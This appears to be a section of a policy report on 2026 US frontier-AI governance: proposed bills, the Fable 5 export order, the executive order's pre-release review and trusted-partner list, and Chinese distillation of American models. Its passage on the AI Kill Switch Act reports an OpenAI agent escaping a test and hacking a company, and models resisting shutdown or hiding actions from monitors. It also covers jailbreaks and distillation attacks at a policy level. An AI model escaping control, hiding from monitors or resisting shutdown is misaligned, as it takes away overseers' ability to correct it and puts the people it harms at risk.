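Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Secretary of Commerce could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The developer could then demand a hearing within the department, where the Secretary would have to justify the order and reveal the information behind it. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Commerce would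 have to publish final orders, with redactions where necessary, and notify Congress of every order within three days.

These rules would have made the Fable 5 order much harder to justify. The few minor flaws Anthropic described seem unlikely to threaten 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. But the rules might not have brought the model back sooner. A provisional order could have kept Fable 5 offline for more than twice as long as the actual ban, and no court could have lifted it in that time except on constitutional grounds. Commerce could also still have banned only foreigners, because the bill allows orders against particular "categories of persons".

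It is also unclear whether Anthropic's main defence, that other models could do the same, would succeed under the bill. Help with a cyber weapon counts as a catastrophic risk only if it "is not publicly available". But a separate exception for public information does not cover what people can get only from other AI models. A developer and the government could each cite this wording in their favour.

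The bill would make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so they could not use export law to avoid the hearing and written finding. But this limit applies only when officials rely on that kind of risk, so Commerce might still be able to send another letter like the one in June if it claimed a lesser threat to national security.

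The AI Kill Switch Act addresses a different danger, that of models acting outside their operators' control. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that its sponsors introduced it days after an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked a technology company. The act would require large providers to be able to stop a model, cut off users' access or suspend individual accounts. The government could order such measures after a model had resisted a shutdown, hidden its actions from monitors or escaped its operator's control. It could also order them after a model's unintended behaviour had killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.

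A company could ask the Homeland Security Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and would receive a decision within five days, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. Failing to comply could cost up to $20 million a day. The Amazon finding would almost certainly not have met the bill's test, because it came from researchers probing the model and caused no reported harm. But the bill does not stop the government from using export controls instead.

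Anthropic's draft uses thresholds similar to the FRONTIER Act's but would let Commerce block a model only after persuading a judge. No other agency could suspend a model. The judge would have to consider the harm a block would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

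The draft also gives outside evaluators a weaker role. As under the FRONTIER Act, they would check developers' models and report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours, but they could certify themselves instead of needing a government licence. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects self-certified evaluators to compete for customers by being cheap and undemanding. Hashim sees some improvements in the draft, including its rules on company security and on models that escape containment, but considers it much weaker overall, partly because Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

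After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

Anthropic's draft would give a company the best protection against another sudden shutdown, but it could delay action by days in a real emergency while Commerce prepared its case. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could act at once, but a mistaken order could last for weeks before a judge considered the evidence. The Atlantic Council proposes a written finding before any suspension, notice to Congress within 48 hours and automatic expiry after 30 days. Adding a court hearing within the first few days would be better still, since the government could act quickly without keeping a widely used model offline on evidence no judge had seen.

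## The US government's pre-release review and list of trusted partners

The export order stopped two models that Anthropic had already released. The US government also tests some frontier models before release, and since June 2026 it has had a say in which organisations may use them first. Officials call these organisations trusted partners. The executive order behind the scheme makes participation voluntary, but critics argue that developers can no longer realistically refuse. The government has kept most of the details secret, so some are known only through journalists' unnamed sources.

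### CAISI's testing agreements

Government testing began as technical cooperation. CAISI, the Commerce Department centre whose researchers later tested Fable 5's safeguards, examines models under agreements with their developers. The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

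Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with weaker safeguards or none. A model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one, so a tester who sees only the refusal learns little about what would happen after a jailbreak. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments.

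CAISI presents the agreements as a way to share information and encourage voluntary product improvements. In its announcement, it does not mention any power to delay a release or choose who may use a model. The government added both ideas to its plans a month later.

### What the executive order provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Section 3 of the order, published as White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a process with four parts:

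1. **A classified benchmark.** Officials measure the cyber capabilities of AI models and set a threshold. A model that passes it is a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic espionage, decides where the threshold lies after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.
2. **An early answer for developers.** A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
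3. **Government access.** The developer can let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. **Joint choice of partners.** The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that get early access, with the aim of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners. The word "other" suggests that the government itself counts as the first trusted partner. News reports often describe the 30 days as a review before public release, including ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), an Associated Press story, and Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order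 Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), expects a narrower release to partners after the government's period, and a public release later.

The total delay before public release can easily exceed the government's 30 days because the order puts no limit on the partner phase, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out. If a developer gave the government a covered model on 1 September and the government used the full 30 days, partners would get the model on 1 October. If the developer then wanted a month of feedback from them, the public would not get it until November. An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days.

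Officials also added a clause to the final version, according to Just Security, that rules out reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. The clause doesn't limit officials' powers under other laws, which section 5 of the order expressly preserves, so it is narrower than the ban on government control over releases that some summaries describe. Commerce used one of those powers ten days later, when it applied export controls to Anthropic's models.

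Section 5 also provides that the order creates no enforceable rights, so a company that failed to become a trusted partner could not sue the government for breaking the order's terms.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers it significant that an intelligence agency, the NSA, leads the evaluation of commercial AI models. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, and because its benchmark is secret, developers cannot train their models to do well or badly on it. But the secrecy also prevents a developer outside the process from predicting whether its next model will be covered. IAPS, a think tank on AI policy, identified the definition of a covered model as one of the main questions the order left open.

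The threshold also concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was unremarkable at hacking would not be a covered frontier model under the order.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

The government intervened in a major release before the framework existed. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios attributed this to an unnamed source and described it as the first such pre-launch request to an American developer. The source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the day before, and reportedly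 wanted all the relevant parts of the government to test and approve it.

OpenAI confirmed the request on 26 June in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It offered the flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper models to a "small group of trusted partners" through its API and its coding product, Codex. The group had roughly 20 members, according to ABC News, and OpenAI did not name them.

It is not entirely clear who chose these customers. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that officials only received a list. The Associated Press reported that the administration had approved the partners. The Next Web (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, described officials approving access customer by customer.

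OpenAI's test results gave officials some reason for caution. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. Sol also produced only about a third as much text in doing so. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, however, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete exploit on its own. OpenAI rated it below its Critical level for cyber capability, and had used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. These results justify a closer look at the safeguards, but they do not show that 20 customers was the right number or that a public launch two weeks earlier would have been dangerous.

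CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI had announced the launch late the previous evening and was already expanding the preview worldwide. The public got all three models on 9 July, 13 days after the first partners did.

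A White House official disputed the report. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The claim that the government cleared GPT-5.6 rests on a single unnamed source. Other outlets repeated it, and *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) attributed it to Axios. The evidence for the original restriction is much stronger, because OpenAI announced that it was limiting the preview at the government's request.

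OpenAI complied but argued that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, defenders and foreign partners who need them. It had agreed because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release while it helped the administration design a repeatable process. Altman had told employees much the same in a memo.

The case also departed from the order's division of labour. Trump had put the NSA, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security in charge, and they only had to consult Commerce, among other departments. With GPT-5.6, Commerce's own centre tested the model and the Commerce Secretary spoke to OpenAI. Quartz (2026) observed that the result also went beyond a voluntary review, since OpenAI ended up with a customer list that the government had helped to curate.

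### Gold Eagle and the July reports

In mid-July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A separate section of the executive order had called for one, to be run with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that chose to join. Its tasks are to coordinate the search for flaws, check that reported flaws are real, decide which need fixing first and help distribute the patches.

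A clearinghouse could help with the overload that Project Glasswing exposed. If five companies point similar models at the same open-source library, its maintainers may receive five reports of one flaw and several of flaws that don't exist. A clearinghouse can divide the work beforehand and remove duplicates afterwards. It can't give maintainers more time to write fixes, which was the scarcest resource in Glasswing's first months.

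CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 17 July that officials had begun to choose which companies could use the newest models. One source said the Gold Eagle clearinghouse would put the White House in charge of these decisions. The government would also have to explicitly approve each partner in future releases to selected partners. CNBC concluded that the future of Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak was in doubt. A White House official again replied that the government does not approve releases and that all cooperation is voluntary.

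The order supports only part of CNBC's account. It describes the clearinghouse as a way to find and fix flaws, and gives it no role in deciding who may use a model. Section 3 separately allows officials to help select trusted partners, but only with a developer that has chosen to take part. If the White House did use Gold Eagle to approve companies, it went beyond the order Trump signed.

Later events suggest that the sources were right about the government's influence but overestimated its extent. Anthropic and OpenAI still handle admissions themselves, and Anthropic's published rules provide for a joint review with the government only at the highest tier.

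### The unpublished August framework

The agencies' 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, the White House said the voluntary framework was complete but would not reveal what it contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The order requires secrecy for the benchmark but not for the framework. Asked about this, an official said the government does not have to "broadcast" everything that is unclassified.

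Some companies saw much more than the public did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. On 4 August, White House staff went over the finished version with industry, including Nvidia employees, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Companies that were not invited did not learn the contents. Consulting the three laboratories made sense, because they understand the models and would have to follow the procedure. But their smaller competitors had no chance to object to terms that might suit only a large company. Nobody has disclosed which changes the three laboratories asked for or obtained.

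Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* gives the best account of the contents, based on several people briefed on the meetings. The table compares the text of the order with what they and other unnamed sources told journalists.

| | Text of the executive order | Accounts from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Which models the process covers | Models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
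| Open models | No exemption | Outside the framework |
| Who runs the review | The NSA Director decides on the threshold; several agencies design the process | Officials from several offices take part; Commerce manages the reviews |
| Security | Terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, with no details | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
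| Who selects trusted partners | The developer and the government together | The White House approves them, which it denies |
| Duty to take part | None | None, but companies want to stay in the government's "good graces" |

The reported definition is broader and vaguer than the order's. "National security risks" could include biological weapons as well as hacking. But the framework does not clearly define these risks or "state-of-the-art", according to Axios' sources, so a developer just behind the leaders could not easily tell whether it was covered. The framework would probably exclude many companies with less advanced models.

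The security terms are more concrete. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limited employee access and a detailed log of everyone who used it. These precautions are sensible for an unreleased model that may be unusually good at hacking, because a thief who copied the weights would escape every later control. They could also slow a developer's own research if it relies on its newest model and has to work without it for a month. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes the tests more realistic, since an early version may behave differently from the final product, but it leaves less time to fix a serious problem without delaying the launch.

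### Why the framework leaves out open models

The framework reportedly states explicitly that nothing in it restricts open models after release. This is a surprising gap if the purpose is to prevent harm. Nobody can recall published weights, so a review before release is worth more for an open-weight model than for a closed one with the same abilities.

One practical argument against reviewing open models is that the strongest ones mostly come from Chinese companies, which have no reason to submit them to the US government. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told reporters that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for such models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Reviewing only American open models could put them at a disadvantage without limiting access to Chinese ones. American companies were also campaigning for open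 weights that summer.

But leaving out all open models also creates an imbalance. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought it could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". American developers of closed models may lose weeks to a review while a competitor releases a similar open model immediately. The administration could still restrict the use of Chinese models in other ways. Officials had considered several, according to Axios, including trade restrictions and an order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. None of these measures would require tests of American open-weight models before release.

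### Who can become a trusted partner?

Early access to a covered model is valuable because a bank can test its systems before criminals have the same tool, and a security company can build a product before its competitors. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests that membership of the trusted-partner programme may be among the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, and describes confusion about the programme outside the administration.

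The order offers little guidance to a company that wants to become a trusted partner. It mentions critical infrastructure, and elsewhere directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. It gives no procedure for applying, no deadline for a decision and no appeal. OpenAI's admission decisions are also hard to challenge, but the company publishes an application form and a list of minimum requirements.

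Foreign governments and companies know even less. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and the United Kingdom did not answer Axios' questions. This uncertainty is awkward for allies whose institutes test American models, and for foreign companies that run the same vulnerable software as American companies.

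In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Several senators had also written to ask for information. The framework was still secret on 13 October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic questions that remained unsettled, including which models it covers, who has seen it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

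The most detailed criticism of the scheme also comes from Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he imagines the government naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democratic one. He also imagines the president delaying one company's model while letting through a competitor's in which the president's family had invested. Conner offers no evidence that either has happened, but his examples show why secrecy is a greater problem for the partner list than for the benchmark. Secrecy might prevent cheating on the benchmark, but publishing the rules for choosing partners would mainly help outsiders notice favouritism.

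### The Super Intelligence Force

By early October, Commerce had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to sources cited in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had privately encouraged this kind of oversight. Others, including David Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael, feared it would slow development or reduce competition.

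On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force meant to bring these efforts together. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and Michael is one of three vice chairs. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of AI models. The study could give officials a reason to look beyond cyber capabilities, which are the only ones the June order requires them to measure.

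So far the task force has relied mostly on promises from companies. Its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Stan (2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Michael is to build a system through which developers give the government early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents. Clayton and the National Cyber Director lead a working group on an accord that AI companies signed with Trump in September, which he has called "morally binding". Clayton may also let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

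The accord gained its first deadlines on 3 December. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

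Scott Kupor, another vice chair, argues that audits and reports to boards can be as effective as government supervision because securities law gives them force. Directors and executives of a listed company can indeed face lawsuits if they mislead investors about a serious risk. But investors' interests differ from the public's, and an auditor who checks a company's controls does not decide who should be able to use its models. None of the December deadlines concerns choosing trusted partners or publishing the August framework.

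### Licensing or voluntary coordination?

Hoefer describes the executive order's framework as "a pre-release cooperation mechanism" because the order lacks the features of an ordinary licensing system. It does not require a company to get permission before selling a model, give officials a known standard for judging applications, or penalize companies that sell without permission. The White House describes the framework in similar terms.

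Conner argues that the government has built the equivalent of a licensing system without a law, and that the export order against Anthropic implicitly threatens every developer that might refuse a request. Two weeks after Commerce forced Fable 5 offline, OpenAI dropped its planned open launch of GPT-5.6. Sacks said that Anthropic had first refused a request to fix or withdraw its model, and if he is right, the threat was more than theoretical. Fenwick mentions that the federal government also has a quieter form of pressure as an important customer of many of these companies.

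But the OpenAI case is weaker evidence than it first appears. Axios' source said the company had been working with officials on the release since before the Fable 5 shutdown. OpenAI also gave its own reasons for a gradual launch, including uncertainty about how people might combine the model with other tools, so it might have agreed to some restrictions without any threat. The dispute over Fable 5 concerned a particular jailbreak in a model that was already public, so it doesn't show what Commerce would do to a company that simply declined a review.

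Conner is probably right that the arrangement works like licensing in practice for the few companies that develop leading closed models. OpenAI said publicly that it disliked the arrangement, but complied. A company in its position has to assume that officials who ask for a delay could impose one, because they have already used export controls against a competitor. But "licensing" suggests something more settled and comprehensive than the current scheme. The scheme doesn't cover open models, and no developer is publicly known to have refused a review, so it is unclear whether refusal would bring a penalty.

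The informal system also lacks protections that a licence would normally provide. A developer does not know in advance what result would satisfy the government, and if officials ask for more time, it receives no written decision to challenge. Ropes & Gray warned in June that the voluntary arrangements could become expectations that companies feel bound to meet. Developers would then bear most of the burdens of regulation with few of the legal rights that usually accompany it.

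Writing a formal standard would be hard. Just Security compares the review with the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new medicines, but notes that scientists can test a drug with a known formula, whereas a model's behaviour changes with fine-tuning, how people use it and the systems it connects to. Researchers also disagree about how to measure many of the harms. These problems are a good reason to avoid a single pass mark for every model, but officials could still commit to deadlines and to explaining their decisions in writing.

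Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The bills introduced in July would do some of this. Other improvements need no legislation. For example, the administration could publish the criteria for trusted partners now and keep the benchmark secret, since the White House official said the framework is unclassified.

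## Distillation and theft: copying a model without permission

Checks on users protect a closed model only while nobody else can copy it. A thief who takes the weights has the model itself. A rival can also copy some of the model's abilities without taking the weights. This technique, called distillation, involves collecting the model's answers through the API and training another model on them.

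In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a huge scale. The American companies' defences also affect many customers who have never tried to copy a model.

### How distillation works

Distillation uses a strong "teacher" model to improve a weaker "student". Google researchers introduced it in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner's 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. In that version, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. For a photo of a husky, the teacher might assign 80% to "dog", 19% to "wolf" and 1% to "car". By learning to reproduce all three numbers, the student also learns that huskies look more like wolves than cars, which the label "dog" alone would not teach it.

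Customers of a chatbot usually see only the finished text, so they have to train the student model on that. Suppose a developer asks a strong model, the teacher, how long a 180-kilometre journey takes at 120 kilometres an hour. The teacher answers that 180 divided by 120 is 1.5, so the journey takes an hour and a half. The developer saves the question and answer as one training example. The student then reads the question and estimates, word by word, how likely each possible next word is. Its penalty for each word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word the teacher used. If the student gave "divided" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 2.3; at a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.1. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty. One example changes very little, but many thousands can teach the student to solve similar problems it has never seen.

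Companies routinely distil their own models, as Google does to make its cheaper Gemini Flash models. Academics also distil commercial models for research, which most developers tolerate if the result does not compete with their products. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes authorised distillation, which a company does with its own models or under a permissive licence, from adversarial distillation, which can use the same training method but often breaks the teacher model's terms of use.

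### Protecting the weights

Stealing a model's weights is harder than distillation but yields much more. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and is a former OpenAI board member, estimates that a leading model's weights fill several terabytes. A thief avoids months of research and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND, defines five levels of security for a model's weights. Each level is based on the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

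| Security level | Attacker it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who look for easy targets and make a moderate effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime gangs and malicious insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies, when the model is a top priority |

The security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that the report covers 38 distinct kinds of attack. The report's benchmarks for the security levels were preliminary. The first revision of a detailed standard for the highest level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026. The standard assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known.

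Leading developers have not publicly stated which security level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. Outsiders can only estimate it. A government or partner that relies on a developer to keep a dangerous model in-house therefore cannot tell whether the developer could stop a criminal gang, let alone a foreign intelligence service.

Thieves have already taken other valuable material from the industry. Toner gives several examples, none involving a frontier model's weights. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023. In January 2026, a US court convicted a Google employee of taking confidential files, many of them about AI chips. In April 2026, there was a breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to leading US developers. Research ideas may be even harder to protect than weights, since a thief doesn't need to copy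 a large file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some of them.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic made the first detailed accusation on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google published similar, less detailed findings around the same time. The accusers said the Chinese companies used false accounts and resellers to get around restrictions and avoid detection.

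The alleged scale then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). By September it was accusing seven Chinese developers of distilling Claude, and it attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation (ClawBeat, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026). It also alleged that some of the developers had fed their own users' conversations into Claude. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

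In an April memo to federal agencies, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based groups of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July he said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its new model, Kimi K3 (Washington Examiner, *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*). On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. MeriTalk reports that the agencies traced the activity to at least late 2024 and listed Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models among the targets.

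Anthropic's February account gives the most specific evidence. The company says it matched technical details of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and to particular DeepSeek researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and compared the campaign's timing with MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Other companies had seen the same groups on their own services.

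If these details are accurate, they are strong evidence that the three developers were behind the requests. But Anthropic published only a description of its records, so outsiders cannot check the match. It also has a commercial interest in the outcome, and it used the findings to argue for chip export controls it already supported. And a company that sees only incoming requests cannot observe what a rival later does with the answers.

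The public evidence about Kimi K3 is thinner. Kratsios said the government "has information" but did not publish it with his accusation. When Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, Fable 5 had been on general release for less than three weeks in total because of the June export order. That was long enough to collect a great many answers, as MiniMax's quick switch suggests, but it left little time to train on them. Fable could plausibly have improved K3 in the last stages of training, but it could hardly have been the basis for the whole model.

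### The Chinese response

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusations against them. Moonshot had not answered Kratsios when Park (2026) wrote about K3 in *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*.

The Chinese embassy called the April claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. On 27 July the Commerce Ministry said that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and did not account for how soon Chinese models had followed American ones (Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026)). The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and called the US position a double standard.

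Differences in licensing terms weaken the double-standard argument. Many Chinese models are open-weight, and their licences may allow an American company to train on their outputs, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models. The White House made a similar distinction in July when it defended "legitimate" distillation and open models while condemning covert copying, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The ministry has a stronger case when it questions the law. Toner describes the conduct as a breach of contract and says only that it "could potentially" count as improperly acquiring trade secrets, so it remains contested whether the conduct is "theft".

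### Defences that affect every customer

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A ban based on ownership is simple but crude. It shuts out a Chinese retailer's Singapore office that wants help with bookkeeping, while a determined laboratory can easily evade it by buying access from a reseller. Anthropic reported that one resale network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

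Developers have therefore added checks within the countries they serve. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the categories people had most often exploited to open false accounts. These customers are also the least likely to have a long business record, so honest students and new companies face more obstacles than large corporations.

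The Forum reports that developers also typically hide a model's full reasoning from users. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps make especially good training data because they teach the student a method as well as a result. Hiding the full reasoning protects the developer, but it gives customers less information about why the model recommended a particular medical test or line of code.

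Account monitoring is more selective. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. A single such request looks ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. Anthropic has built classifiers to recognise these patterns and is working on ways to make answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

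The Forum acknowledges that every common distillation method also has harmless uses. A company that tests its own chatbot by having Claude grade thousands of answers may look much like a rival building a training set. Toner expects many stricter defences to flag legitimate work by mistake, which would make American models less attractive to buy. She prefers measures that also help against other threats, such as sharing intelligence about attackers.

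Congress is also considering penalties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require a public list of companies that extract American models and allow sanctions against them. Penalties would target the copiers more directly than another check on every user would, but cloud companies would have to screen customers for links to listed companies.

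### Sharing warnings between competitors

Banning an account protects only the developer's own models, because the same person can move to a competitor. Developers can warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share safety information. On 6 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet announced that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese copying (FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026)).

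The agreement covers three kinds of information, as set out in Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026):

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and corrupted training data
- threats, including possible attackers, their methods and technical signs of an attack
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

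Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve safeguards or detect unauthorised access. By February 2026 they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and details of security flaws, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum plans to bring in other frontier developers, starting with a pilot.

Antitrust law makes the companies cautious because they compete for the same customers. According to Just Security, which cites an April Bloomberg report, they still shared only limited information about distillation because they were unsure what the law allowed. A court would probably accept a narrow exchange of technical warning signs after weighing its benefits against any harm to competition. But lawyers would have to assess each arrangement separately, which is slow when attackers change accounts every day. The Law Reform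 Institute, where the article's author works, has asked US antitrust agencies for guidance like their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which reassured companies that they could share information about ordinary hacking.

Clearer rules would help, but they should also protect customers. If one company wrongly links a start-up to a distillation campaign and warns five others, the start-up could lose access to most leading American models at once. The Forum's public account of the agreement does not describe any way for a customer to find out about such a warning or appeal it.

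### How much of a rival's progress can distillation explain?

US officials and outside researchers disagree about how important distillation is. The September advisory calls it the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anthropic says the companies' advances depend on it "in significant part". Toner sees strong evidence that the Chinese companies distil American models, but thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only reason, or even the main one, that they keep up. She gives at least as much weight to other causes, including their own research and other forms of theft.

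A rough calculation supports her caution. Toner puts the general training data of a frontier model at several trillion words. If each of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 words, they would total 151 billion words, or about 5% of a three-trillion-word collection. At the same length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges from the February report would come to 0.005%. These percentages understate the material's value, since a few thousand well-chosen solutions can teach a skill that billions of ordinary web pages do not. But the material is not much use until a developer has built a capable student model, which takes chips, engineers and a lot of other data. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* adds that large-scale distillation also requires substantial computing power.

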